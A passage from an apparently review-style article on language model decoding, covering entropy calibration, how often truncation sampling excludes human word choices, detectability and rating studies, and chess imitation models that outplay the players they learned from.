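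Lowering the temperature brings the entropy back down, and the temperature needed is similar for large and small models. But lowering it also raises the loss on human text, meaning that the decoder gives less probability to what people write. Cao and colleagues found the same tradeoff in instruction-tuned models. In some of the largest, the entropy ended up below the human rate, so correcting it means adding uncertainty.

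The trade is avoidable in principle. Braverman and colleagues proved that raising the probability of every whole text to a suitable power corrects the entropy without increasing the loss. This is the power distribution again, and computing it would require summing over all possible texts. They also tried a correction that needs less computation and looks one token ahead, and it lowered the perplexity of an older model's generated text by almost 20 points. Cao and colleagues later proved that adjusting each token for the expected entropy of everything after it would also work, if one could predict that entropy accurately. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every position, and they call it impractical.

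### EPIC and its lookahead

In January 2026 Ahmed and Singh published a practical relative of these corrections, called EPIC. It changes the probability of each candidate token y according to the uncertainty of the text likely to follow it:

q_α(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(−α · H_k(y))

Here q is the model's own distribution and H_k(y) is the lookahead entropy, the model's expected total conditional entropy over the next k tokens if it writes y. The decoder estimates H_k(y) by generating a few short continuations and adding up the conditional entropies along each. The calibration test used k = 4.

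Estimating lookahead entropy for tens of thousands of tokens at every step would be far too slow. EPIC instead uses the fact that adding random Gumbel noise to every log-probability and taking the largest result is equivalent to sampling. Lookahead entropy can change a result only within known bounds, so the decoder can skip any token that has no chance of having the largest result. Ahmed and Singh calculate that about four tokens per step need a full evaluation. They describe the sampling as exact, which is true given the entropy values, but those values are estimated from two to four continuations.

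Ahmed and Singh choose α to minimise the loss on held-out text, or on text that a larger model has written for the same task. In the second case, the target is the larger model's information rate rather than a human one. The loss is a convex function of α, so a simple search can find its single minimum. At that minimum, the average lookahead entropy of the tokens EPIC would choose equals that of the tokens in the data, and the loss is no higher than before.

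The paper says that this formula makes both repetitive and nonsensical continuations less likely. It can't do both at once. With a positive α, exp(−αH) always falls as H rises, and with a negative α it always rises. Suppose three tokens lead to a loop, to normal prose and to gibberish, with lookahead entropies of 0.4, 12 and 30, and compare the factors by which EPIC multiplies their probabilities before rescaling:

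| | Loop | Normal prose | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead entropy | 0.4 | 12 | 30 |
| Factor at α = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Factor at α = −0.1 | 1.04 | 3.3 | 20 |

A positive α suppresses gibberish but makes the loop more than three times as likely relative to normal prose. A negative α suppresses the loop but boosts gibberish the most. According to a footnote in the paper, positive values favour predictable continuations and negative values favour diverse ones. Penalising both the loop and gibberish would require a factor that peaks in the middle, such as one based on the squared distance from a target entropy.

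A single α can correct an average that is off in one direction, and a base model whose entropy drifts upwards has that kind of error. The proof covers only the next token after a stretch of text from the data, whereas the drift happens when a model continues its own output. The evidence for that case is experimental. In Ahmed and Singh's calibration test, the entropy of EPIC's generated text stayed close to the target, while top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling consistently missed it. Min-p keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's.

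The quality tests used stories, news summaries and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. ChatGPT-5 judged the stories and summaries in pairs, comparing each method's output with min-p's.

| Decoder | Stories won against min-p | Summaries won against min-p | GSM8K correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 58% | 56% | 85.4% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 54% | 49% | 72.0% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.9 | 51% | 52% | 74.4% |
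| Typical, τ = 0.95 | 43% | 49% | 74.4% |
| Min-p | – | – | 75.6% |
| Greedy | – | – | 79.3% |

EPIC came first in every column. Its stories resembled one another less than those of the truncation methods, and about as much as the human stories did. The writing results are encouraging, but one model did all the judging, with no human raters. The writing test also left out the most obvious comparison, plain sampling at temperature 1, so the results don't show how much EPIC improves on it. The only temperature setting it included was 1.5, which produced gibberish and won 0% of the story comparisons.

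The percentages make the mathematics result look stronger than it is. Every accuracy figure in the paper is a multiple of 1/82, which suggests a test of 82 questions. If so, EPIC answered 70 correctly and greedy search 65, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, a human information rate may not have produced it, since a positive α also steers the model towards continuations it is confident about, much as sharpening does.

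### A band measured on human text

To find a model's normal entropy level, Arora and colleagues run it on human text and record its conditional entropy at each position, smoothed over the previous few tokens. A band of 1.5 standard deviations on either side of the average covers about 87% of the values. Their stable entropy hypothesis is that a decoder will produce good, human-like text if its smoothed entropy mostly stays inside this band.

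One objection to the expected-information hypothesis is that it takes its target from the model's own samples at temperature 1. Those samples score poorly on MAUVE and on overlap with the real continuation, so they are an odd standard for good text. The drift that Braverman and colleagues measured strengthens this objection. If a model's samples are more surprising than human writing, a decoder that matches their information rate perfectly will still miss the human rate.

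Arora and colleagues have a separate objection to local typicality, which also takes its reference point from the text being generated. Suppose the model is stuck in a loop, and the loop's next word has a probability of 0.99 while 100 other words share the rest equally. The conditional entropy is then 0.15 bits, and the surprisal of the looping word is 0.01 bits. These values are close, so the word counts as locally typical and the decoder keeps it. With a fixed entropy band, the decoder could detect that the entropy had collapsed.

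Their own decoder changes how it picks tokens when the entropy leaves the band. It normally takes the most likely token. If the entropy rises above the band, it samples instead, because the most likely token is then less reliable. If the entropy stays below the band for five tokens in a row, it goes back five tokens and tries the next most likely token there. Because it handles the two cases separately, it can respond to both loops and gibberish, which a single α can't.

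The decoder chose the most likely token nearly 60% of the time when GPT-2 XL continued Wikipedia articles. Eight people compared its text with that of other decoders, using 100 samples for each comparison. They preferred it to top-k sampling 64% of the time and to typical sampling 57% of the time, though 57% is a slim margin with only 100 samples. Its text stayed closer to the topic of the real article than text from typical sampling did, but it was more repetitive.

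In its best configuration, the decoder was outside the band 11.6% of the time, compared with 13.6% for human continuations. That fits Tsipidi and colleagues' finding that people depart from the average information rate for reasons, so a decoder with a steadier rate than theirs is no longer imitating them in that respect.

### Mistakes at a human rate

A text can match the average information rate of human writing without resembling it. Under GPT-2 Large, human writing averages 3.6 bits per token, the model's own greedy loops average 0.6, and random tokens would average about 15.6. A text that loops for four fifths of its length and is random for the rest therefore averages 3.6 bits, the same as human writing. Holding the rate near its normal level throughout the text, as Arora and colleagues try to do, rules this out. The real achievement of these methods is keeping a model from both looping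 and producing random text.

Matching the information rate of human writing doesn't make text true. Suppose the six probabilities in the drinks example belonged to six possible years for a historical event, with 0.5 on the correct year and 0.2 on a common mistake. Typical sampling at τ = 0.2 would choose the mistake every time, because its surprisal of 2.32 bits is closer to the expected 2.06 bits than the correct year's 1 bit. Surprisal depends only on the probability the model assigns to a word, so a false sentence can have the same information rate as human writing throughout.

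Matching the human rate can penalize a better text. In the example from Yoshida and colleagues, writers misspell one word in ten. Whether a word is misspelled then contributes 0.47 bits per word on average, but only 0.15 bits per word in a story without mistakes. A decoder that had to match the human rate would need to add surprise to make up the difference, and a spelling mistake would do this as well as a fresh image.

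## The human word choices that decoders leave out

Two texts can have the same average surprisal but use entirely different words, so a stricter test of imitation is whether a decoder could have produced the words people wrote. Truncation excludes part of the vocabulary at every step, and people sometimes choose words from that part. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (March 2026, later revised) measures how often they do.

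### The exclusion rate

The researchers moved through human texts one token at a time. At each position t, they gave a model the human text so far and noted the set A_t of tokens that a decoder would keep. If the next human token x_t wasn't in A_t, the decoder could never have written it there, and they counted an exclusion:

exclusion rate = (positions where x_t is not in A_t) / (all positions)

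In the drinks example, top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps only "tea" and "coffee", so if a writer has a character pour cocoa, the word "cocoa" counts as one exclusion.

The study used 5,261 human texts from fiction, Wikipedia and news. The table shows averages over five models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters.

| Decoder | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 1 (greedy search) | 49.5% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
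| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.8 | 15.6% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 3.9% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.99 | 0.8% |

About three quarters of human tokens were among the model's five most likely, so decoders can easily produce most human word choices. But excluding even one token in a passage makes the whole passage impossible to reproduce. If exclusions were independent, nucleus sampling at 0.9 could reproduce only about one in 4,000 human passages of 100 tokens.

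Most of the excluded tokens are in content words, such as nouns and verbs, rather than function words, such as "the" and "of". In a separate analysis of three small GPT-2 models, k = 10 excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words and 12.0% of those in function words. At k = 50 the figures were 24.4% and 2.7%. Adverbs, verbs and adjectives had the highest exclusion rates, with more than half of their tokens excluded at k = 10. More tokens are excluded with these models than with the newer ones in the table, so the difference between content and function words is more informative than the percentages themselves.

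For nucleus sampling, the exclusion rate mostly reflects the threshold the user picked. A threshold of 0.9 removes at most 10% of the model's probability at each step, so if the model's probabilities are right on average, people should choose a removed token at most 10% of the time. They did so 8.0% of the time, and the other thresholds fit the same pattern.

That also explains the results for typical sampling, which ranks tokens differently but likewise stops once it has kept a share τ of the probability. At τ = 0.9, its exclusion rate was within 0.1 percentage points of nucleus sampling's. If people choose tokens about as often as the model predicts, it makes little difference which ones make up the removed tenth. At τ = 0.2, the decoder may remove up to 80% of the probability, and it excluded 54.9% of human tokens, more than greedy search did. Yet this setting came closest to the perplexity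 of human stories in Meister and colleagues' experiment.

### Epsilon and eta sampling

A decoder can exclude fewer human choices without letting in more tokens overall. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) points out that nucleus sampling discards fairly likely words in some contexts and keeps very unlikely ones in others. After "My name", GPT-2 Large gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps only that word and drops "was" and "'s". After "The", it keeps more than ten thousand words, whose average probability is therefore below one in ten thousand.

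Their first remedy, epsilon sampling, sets a floor and keeps every token whose probability is above it:

keep y if p(y) > ε

Epsilon sampling removes every token whose probability is below a fixed floor. It keeps at least as much probability as any other rule that keeps the same total number of tokens across a text, because it never drops a token while keeping a less likely one elsewhere. It works poorly at positions like the one after "The", where nearly every good word is unlikely and a practical floor removes most of them. In a blog post, Hewitt advises against epsilon sampling for this reason.

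Eta sampling lowers the floor when the model is uncertain:

keep y if p(y) > η, where η = min(ε, √ε · exp(−h))

Here h is the conditional entropy in natural-log units. With ε = 0.0009, the floor stays at 0.0009 until the entropy reaches about 5 bits, then falls to about 0.00003 at 10 bits.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* compared two floor rules, eta and epsilon sampling, with nucleus and typical sampling. With Qwen2-7B, nucleus and typical sampling at 0.9 each excluded 9.2% of human tokens, eta sampling with ε = 0.0009 excluded 5.3%, and epsilon sampling with a floor of 0.0003 excluded 4.1%. With GPT2-XL, eta sampling excluded 7.0% and epsilon sampling excluded 6.1%, again compared with 9.2% for nucleus and typical sampling.

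Part of this advantage comes from choosing lenient settings. With a floor of 0.0009, epsilon sampling excluded 9.7% of the human word choices for GPT2-XL, slightly more than nucleus sampling. Plain sampling at temperature 1 excludes nothing, so a low exclusion rate can't be the only aim.

Hewitt and colleagues made a fairer comparison by tuning each decoder for the best MAUVE score. They showed people the opening of a long document and two possible endings, and asked which ending more plausibly belonged to it. People chose the eta sampling ending 159 times and the nucleus sampling ending 118 times, with 17 ties. GPT-2 Large also escaped loops more often with eta sampling. When the prompt already contained a phrase repeated several times, the model kept repeating in 26% of continuations with eta sampling, compared with 47% with nucleus sampling and 56% with typical sampling.

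### Detectability as a measure of human-likeness

If truncation removes words that people use, its effect should be detectable in the generated text. To test this, the study that reported the exclusion rates generated 1.86 million continuations with six open models and 59 decoding settings, then trained simple classifiers to distinguish them from the human texts using two features. The first is predictability, the average log-probability per token under a separate reference model. The second is lexical diversity, which measures how rarely the text repeats sequences of two, three or four words.

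They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5. The three types of classifier averaged between 0.968 and 0.974. A classifier trained only on GPT2-XL's output averaged 0.949 on five newer models, almost matching the 0.950 average of classifiers trained on those models' own output. The features therefore pick up something that models released years apart have in common.

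The link with excluded words is weaker than this suggests. As k rose from 1 to 15, the AUC of top-k sampling fell from 0.988 to 0.924, as expected. But at k = 50, where the exclusion rate is even lower, the AUC rose to 0.955. The models' default generation settings stayed active in these runs, which may partly explain this.

Results for the floor rules were also mixed. For Qwen2-7B, text generated with settings that excluded fewer human tokens was harder to detect, and the most lenient setting lowered the AUC by about 0.14. For GPT2-XL, the same setting raised the AUC slightly with one type of classifier and lowered it by about 0.1 with another.

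The first version of the study attributed most of the differences in detectability to truncation, but the revised version gives the models a larger role. AUC was 0.18 higher for models that don't use the Transformer, the standard design for language models, while the averages for the decoding methods were all within 0.05 of one another.

### Ratings of human and machine text

Some of the texts that were hardest to detect were sampled at temperature 1. One classifier scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, on news written by Falcon 2. But text that is hard to detect isn't necessarily good. In the experiment by Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, raters had ranked plain samples from GPT-2 last by a wide margin.

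*The Truncation Blind Spot* tests the relationship directly with ratings from an earlier study. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, took 50 openings from Wikipedia and news articles and collected six continuations of each, one human and five from Qwen 2.5-7B. Two of that paper's authors rated all 300 continuations from 1 to 5 without knowing their sources. The low scores for contrastive search and beam search mentioned earlier come from these ratings. Human text scored highest, followed by nucleus sampling and then top-k sampling.

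Across the 300 texts, the correlation between these ratings and a classifier's estimate of whether a machine wrote the text was 0.097, too small to distinguish from zero. This is striking because the instructions define quality partly as how "human-like" a text seems, so the raters were rewarding human-likeness as they perceived it. However, there were only two raters, and they agreed only moderately (0.32, where 1 is perfect).

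The same definition weakens the ratings as evidence that human text is better, because a continuation that improved on the human one without sounding human would have lost points.

In *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked raters about quality and diversity separately, and human-likeness was part of neither question. Their decoder, entropy equilibrium sampling, adds tokens from most to least probable while the kept tokens' probabilities are more even than a threshold set by their combined probability, so it keeps few tokens when the model is confident and more when it isn't. Raters compared continuations of Wikipedia text that Llama 3.1 8B generated with this decoder against 50 texts from each alternative. The table shows their quality judgments.

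| Alternative | New decoder better | Equal | Alternative better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 4 | 36 | 10 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.8 | 11 | 29 | 10 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 11 | 30 | 9 |
| Typical, τ = 0.2 | 16 | 21 | 13 |
| Eta, ε = 0.004 | 23 | 18 | 9 |

Human raters mostly saw no difference in quality between the human text and the machine text. For diversity, which covered creativity and distinctiveness, they preferred the human text 26 times and the machine text 8 times. An AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the human text for quality in 49 of the 50 pairs, so the human raters' many ties may mean that they weren't reading very closely.

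Among the other decoders, those that exclude fewer human tokens did not consistently do better. On average in other models, top-k sampling with k = 100 excludes 5.6% of human tokens and typical sampling with τ = 0.2 excludes 54.9%, yet the two did about equally well against the same opponent. Eta sampling, which had beaten nucleus sampling in 2022, did worst, though its probability floor was much higher here than in the settings that excluded so few human words. Each comparison used only 50 pairs, so these results are tentative, but they don't support the idea that allowing more human words makes text better.

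### Lost words or removed errors

The exclusion rates may mean that truncation makes text less precise and less varied. For example, a decoder that can't choose "limped" writes "walked" where a human writer would have used the more exact word. This interpretation is consistent with the high exclusion rate of content words and with the raters' preference for human text on diversity.

Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Sampling*, add evidence that at least some of the words removed by truncation are good ones. They drew 100 fairly uncommon words from a dictionary-checked list and found each in ten passages from books published before 1919. Then they tested whether truncation would keep the word at that point, using seven pairs of base and tuned models. Averaged over all settings, truncation kept the word in 29% of cases for base models and 28% for tuned ones. These averages include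 some very strict settings, such as top-k with k = 1, and modern writers might not choose the same words as the writers of those books. But because the list was dictionary-checked, few of the removed words can be misspellings.

The other reading is that truncation mostly removes mistakes. Hewitt and colleagues model a language model's distribution as a mixture:

model = λ · (true distribution) + (1 − λ) · (nearly uniform distribution)

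The second part arises because the training loss grows without limit as the probability of the word that came next approaches zero. A model therefore learns to give every word a little probability. This helps when it scores other people's text, but when it writes, it occasionally chooses a word that doesn't fit the context. In this account, truncation is meant to remove that extra probability.

Comparing the tail's probability with how often people choose from it gives a rough estimate of how much of the tail is hedging. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 removes at most 10% of the probability, and people chose a removed token 8% of the time. Overall, then, the models didn't give the tail much more probability than people do, which weakens the view that it consists mainly of errors. The models may still have put that probability on the wrong words within the tail, and even a small excess can do damage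 in a long text because it has many chances to appear.

Hewitt and colleagues divide the harm a decoder can do into two kinds. It can cut off part of the human probability distribution, and it can still give probability to words that no person would write there. The exclusion rate estimates only the first kind, and it counts every human choice as worth keeping.

That last assumption fails when writers misspell one word in ten. If the intended word is otherwise certain, nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps only the correct spelling, so its exclusion rate is 10% and every exclusion is an improvement. If writers instead choose "walked" nine times in ten and "limped" the tenth time, because the character is hurt, the rate is also 10%, but every exclusion removes the detail that the character is hurt. The test by Hewitt and colleagues includes a case where exclusion is an improvement. When a prompt listed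 countries with their capitals, nucleus sampling allowed only the correct next capital, while epsilon and eta sampling also allowed other continuations.

Books, Wikipedia and news reports contain few misspellings, so typos probably explain little of the 8%. Clumsy phrases and wrong facts could explain more. Testing this would require showing readers the excluded words in their sentences, next to what the decoder would have written instead, which none of these studies did.

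## Chess models that outplay the players they imitate

Chess is a good test of whether a model that only imitates people can outperform them, because a strong chess program can grade almost any move and ratings measure how well a player does overall. In prose, whether "limped" is better than "walked" is partly a matter of taste. Players record their games as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", so a language model can learn chess the way it learns prose.

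Maia, a set of nine chess programs released in 2020, was an early sign that imitators could outplay the players they learned from. Each program learned to predict the moves of players in a narrow rating band. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them.) Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version played above the band it had learned from. They compared Maia 1100, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200, to "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out. It consistently reached a rating of about 1500, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues name it as the main inspiration for their work on transcendence.

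### The cap on exact imitation

Their theory starts with k experts. Given an input x, such as a chess position, expert i picks an output y, such as a move, with probability f_i(y | x). A reward r(x, y) scores each output, and R(f) is the average reward that a distribution f earns over a set of test inputs. A model f̂ achieves transcendence if it earns more than the best of the experts:

R(f̂) > max_i R(f_i)

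Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove in three steps that a perfect imitator can't do this when sampled at temperature 1.

1. The model with the lowest loss is the plain average of the experts: f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ f_i(y | x).
2. The expected reward on an input is Σ r(x, y) · f(y | x), summed over the outputs. This is linear in the probabilities, so the reward of the average is the average of the rewards: R(f̄) = (1/k) · Σ R(f_i).
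3. An average is never larger than the largest number in it, so R(f̄) ≤ max_i R(f_i).

The model matches the best expert only if all the experts are equally good, and otherwise it does worse. Predicting many players may take more skill than any one of them has, but this limit applies to the moves the model makes, regardless of how much skill it has learned.

The first step depends on most of the assumptions. It requires unlimited data, a flexible enough model, and experts who all face the same inputs and are equally likely to label each one.

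The second step scores one output at a time, whereas a chess game depends on many moves. Suppose winning a game requires two particular moves. Player A always plays the first and never the second, and player B does the reverse, so both always lose. A model that averaged the two players independently at each move would play both winning moves in a quarter of its games, and so would outperform both players at temperature 1. But a model whose input includes its first move would continue like the player who makes that move, and would lose every game, as the cap implies. ChessFormer, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained, takes the whole game so far as its input, so it is closer to the second case.

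### How low temperature turns into a vote

If three players each find the best move half the time and otherwise each make a different blunder, a model that perfectly imitates the group gives the best move a probability of 1/2 and each blunder 1/6. Lowering the temperature raises the best move's probability above 1/2.

| Temperature | Best move | Each blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 8.3% |
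| 0.25 | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| Likeliest move only | 100% | 0% |

Each of the three players finds the best move 50% of the time, and so does the model at temperature 1. At any lower temperature, the model finds the best move more often than any of the players.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this. A model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, it would do so by always choosing the most likely output. They describe choosing this way as a majority vote among the experts, but the best move only has to be more common than any other single move, and it may not be any player's most frequent choice. Suppose two players each choose the best move 40% of the time, and in the remaining 60% one blunders on the left of the board and the other on the right. Their average gives the best move 40% and each blunder 30%.

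The effect can be strong when errors are random. Suppose a player plays the best move 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random from 30 legal moves. The best move then has a probability of 13% and every other move 3%, so a model that imitates this player can find the best move in every position by choosing the most likely one. The same is true if the model imitates ten specialists, each perfect in a different tenth of all positions and random in the rest, because their average is the same even though nine of them are guessing in any given position.

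None of this works if the players all make the same blunder. Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives as the basis for majority voting in competition mathematics, also assumes independent errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a case where errors weren't independent and a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

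*Transcendence* weights each output by exp(p/τ), where p is the output's probability and τ is the temperature, instead of by the usual p^(1/τ). With exp(p/τ), the best move in the three-player example would have a probability of 32% at τ = 1 and 39% at τ = 0.5, so temperature 1 wouldn't reproduce the players' average. The proofs still hold because both formulas choose the most likely output as τ approaches zero. The experiments probably used the usual formula, since the paper describes temperature 1 as the original distribution.

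### ChessFormer against Stockfish

To test the theory, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained several 50-million-parameter models on human games played on Lichess, a free chess site, between January and October 2023. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300, and a third from those rated up to 1500. The models read and wrote games one character at a time, and never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

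Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. The levels were weak enough for a fair contest, with ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks its likeliest move, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500 (about 1450 for the 1000 model). A player rated 1450 should score about 93% against a player rated 1000, the highest rating in the 1000 model's training data. These two models outplayed the players in their training data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The 1500 model didn't do so at any temperature.

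To investigate where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the 1000 model had played against the weakest Stockfish level at a temperature of 0.001. In every position, they drew 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish's evaluation to compare the moves' chances of winning.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Matches Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three |
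|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 44.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 47.8% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% |

The gain averaged 2.15 percentage points per move but was concentrated in a few positions, some of which gained more than five points. We would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through an occasional blunder. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned Black's rook to the queen, and every move except one loses a lot of material. As the temperature fell, the model converged on the move that avoids the loss. Games in this sample lasted 38 moves on average, so avoiding a few such blunders can easily decide the result.

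The model was still not a good player. Even at the lowest temperature, it chose Stockfish's top move less than a third of the time, and its average chance of winning against Stockfish's weakest level stayed below 50%.

Some of the gain may also have come from suppressing the model's own errors rather than those it learned from players. Lichess doesn't allow illegal moves, so the data contains none, but ChessFormer could still produce them. Low temperature suppresses unlikely moves whether the model learned them from careless players or produced them because it tracked the position incorrectly, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

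### Why the 1500 model did not improve

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the better players' games were not diverse enough. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, which voting removes. A 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated player in the same way, so voting has less to correct.

They tested this by measuring how much players disagreed. For each common position, they calculated the entropy of the moves players had chosen and divided it by the maximum possible for that number of legal moves. Average disagreement was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500, as it should be if their explanation is right.

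But the measure needs at least 100 recorded moves in a position, and most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so it covers mainly openings and endgames. It also doesn't distinguish blunders from good alternatives. In a position with three equally good moves, players may disagree a lot even though there are no mistakes for a vote to correct.

A simpler possible explanation is that a 50-million-parameter model could not play much above a rating of 1500 without being given the board position. All three models finished near that level, although the rating caps on their training data were very different.

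Maia's results favour this second explanation. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested several programs against people on Lichess, using the version of Maia closest to each opponent's rating. Against opponents rated around 2500, this was the version trained on players rated in the 1900s, and it performed at a level of 2138. The estimate is rough, because Maia scored only 12.5% against players above 2400. Still, it suggests that an imitator given the board position can outplay the players it imitates even when they are rated well above 1500.

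Some of a weak player's mistakes are predictable, so describing the player as a strong player plus noise is also incomplete. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, found that when a player made a terrible blunder, Maia predicted that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. Because such mistakes aren't random, a vote may keep them.

### Where voting falls short of strong players

The main program in the study by Zhang, Jacob and colleagues was Allie, a 355-million-parameter model trained on 91 million human games. Unlike ChessFormer, Allie receives both players' ratings as part of its input, so a user can ask it to play like a 1100-rated or a 2500-rated player. The researchers collected 7,483 games between all the programs and 2,412 people. The table gives the rating that best explains each program's results.

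| Decoding | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, set to the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Likeliest move, set to a rating of 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 |
| Search that varies with the position | 1196 | 2528 |

Against weak players, the model sampled at temperature 1 came within 34 points of the level it was imitating. That is close to what the theory predicts for a good imitator of players of about equal strength.

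Against strong players, the program fell 364 points short. An imperfect imitator can end up well below the cap. Choosing the most likely move gained 124 points but still left the program 240 points behind its opponents. Both versions were set to a rating of 2500 in these games, so the gain is a clean measure of sharpening. Players said that the versions without search gave away pieces in ways that strong players don't.

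Search closed the gap. Before choosing a move, the program played out about 50 continuations on average, with more in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. It scored these continuations using its own estimate of who would win, learned from the results of human games. This is quality-targeting decoding because the program picks moves that lead to better positions, not just moves that people often play.

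Search also didn't make Allie's play less human-like. Allie's first choice matched the human move in 55.9% of test positions with search and 55.7% without it. For players rated 2300 and above, search improved the match, presumably because strong players look ahead too, so the same method helped Allie both imitate experts and find good moves.

Newer models predict human moves slightly better without search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that Maia-3, which has 79 million parameters, matches human moves 57.1% of the time. Chessformer's design is unrelated to that of the earlier ChessFormer, despite the similar name.

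### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia passages. The models answered more accurately as the temperature fell. This supports the idea that sharpening removes errors from language as well as chess. It doesn't demonstrate transcendence, because the test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

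*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an imitator can outperform its sources. Only the first, voting, depends on sharper decoding.

| Route | What the training data must contain | Needs sharper decoding? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill denoising | Errors that differ from person to person | Yes |
| Skill selection | People who write more about what they know | No |
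| Skill generalisation | Knowledge that fits together across people | No |

To study these routes, they invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts. They then trained a language model on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about this world. Because the world was invented, the model couldn't have learned these facts beforehand.

In the denoising test, the model could outperform the experts only by canceling out their individual errors. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. After learning from 100 such experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, which applies no sharpening, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

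Skill selection drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to label every input. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who are always right about their own field and always wrong about the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each field, both score 50%. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field, a perfect imitator scores 90% at temperature 1. It outscores both experts without any change to the decoding because the right person wrote most of the text about each field.

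For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence by selection requires

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here r_x is an expert's expected reward on input x, and g is the probability that a given expert wrote the text for that input. Each expert must tend to write more on inputs where they do better. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at everything and wrote 90% of all the text, the condition would hold, but the model would do worse than the lawyer.

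In the experiments, accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to what they knew. With enough experts, it was nearly perfect even when each one knew only 1% of the facts. But the model again gave its most likely answer and the false beliefs were again random, so voting could have contributed to these results. The claim that selection works at temperature 1 is supported by the mathematics, not by these experiments.

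*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) described this route earlier. An imitator will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, but it will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. Selection helps only where the people who write the most about a subject also know the most about it.

Skill generalisation concerns questions that no single expert can answer. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer won. Neither can say which award the film's writer won, but a model that has learned both facts might combine them. The cap doesn't apply here, because it covers only inputs like those in the training data.

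A one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Training on more varied wordings of the single facts raised this to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate answer first, it got more than 60% right. Writing it down turns the problem back into selection, since some expert knows the answer to each step. The experts in this test made no mistakes for a vote to correct, so the gain came from the model learning to combine facts.

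### Moves that no player would make

Denoising can't produce a new idea, because a perfect imitator's most likely move is always one that some of the players would have made. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write that their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts, and that low temperature only removes errors. Abreu and colleagues also exclude the discovery of new skills from their three routes.

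Cunningham makes a similar distinction. Removing noise and combining specialists can produce a model that beats the best person overall. To beat the best person on each question, a model must do more, such as fill gaps between different people's knowledge, start from better assumptions about the world, or use knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

Chess programs can also learn from the results of their games, which provide an objective reward. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started with a strong network that had learned to imitate a chess engine's search, not human players. They then had it play against itself and rewarded it for good results. Its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly.

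Lowering the temperature couldn't have helped the model solve the puzzles it had been getting wrong, because its most likely move in those puzzles was a mistake. In 71% of them, the winning move was the model's second choice. Lowering the temperature would have made that move even less likely, while training with a reward can make it the first choice.

The results depended heavily on the choice of reward. A copy of the network trained only on puzzles improved the most at solving them but lost about 260 rating points in actual games. Another copy, trained by playing against itself with no penalty for abandoning moves the original network had rated highly, ended up playing a single opening line. Even the successful version mostly promoted moves that the original network had ranked close behind its top choice. It solved no puzzle for which the original network had given the winning move a probability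 below about 5%.

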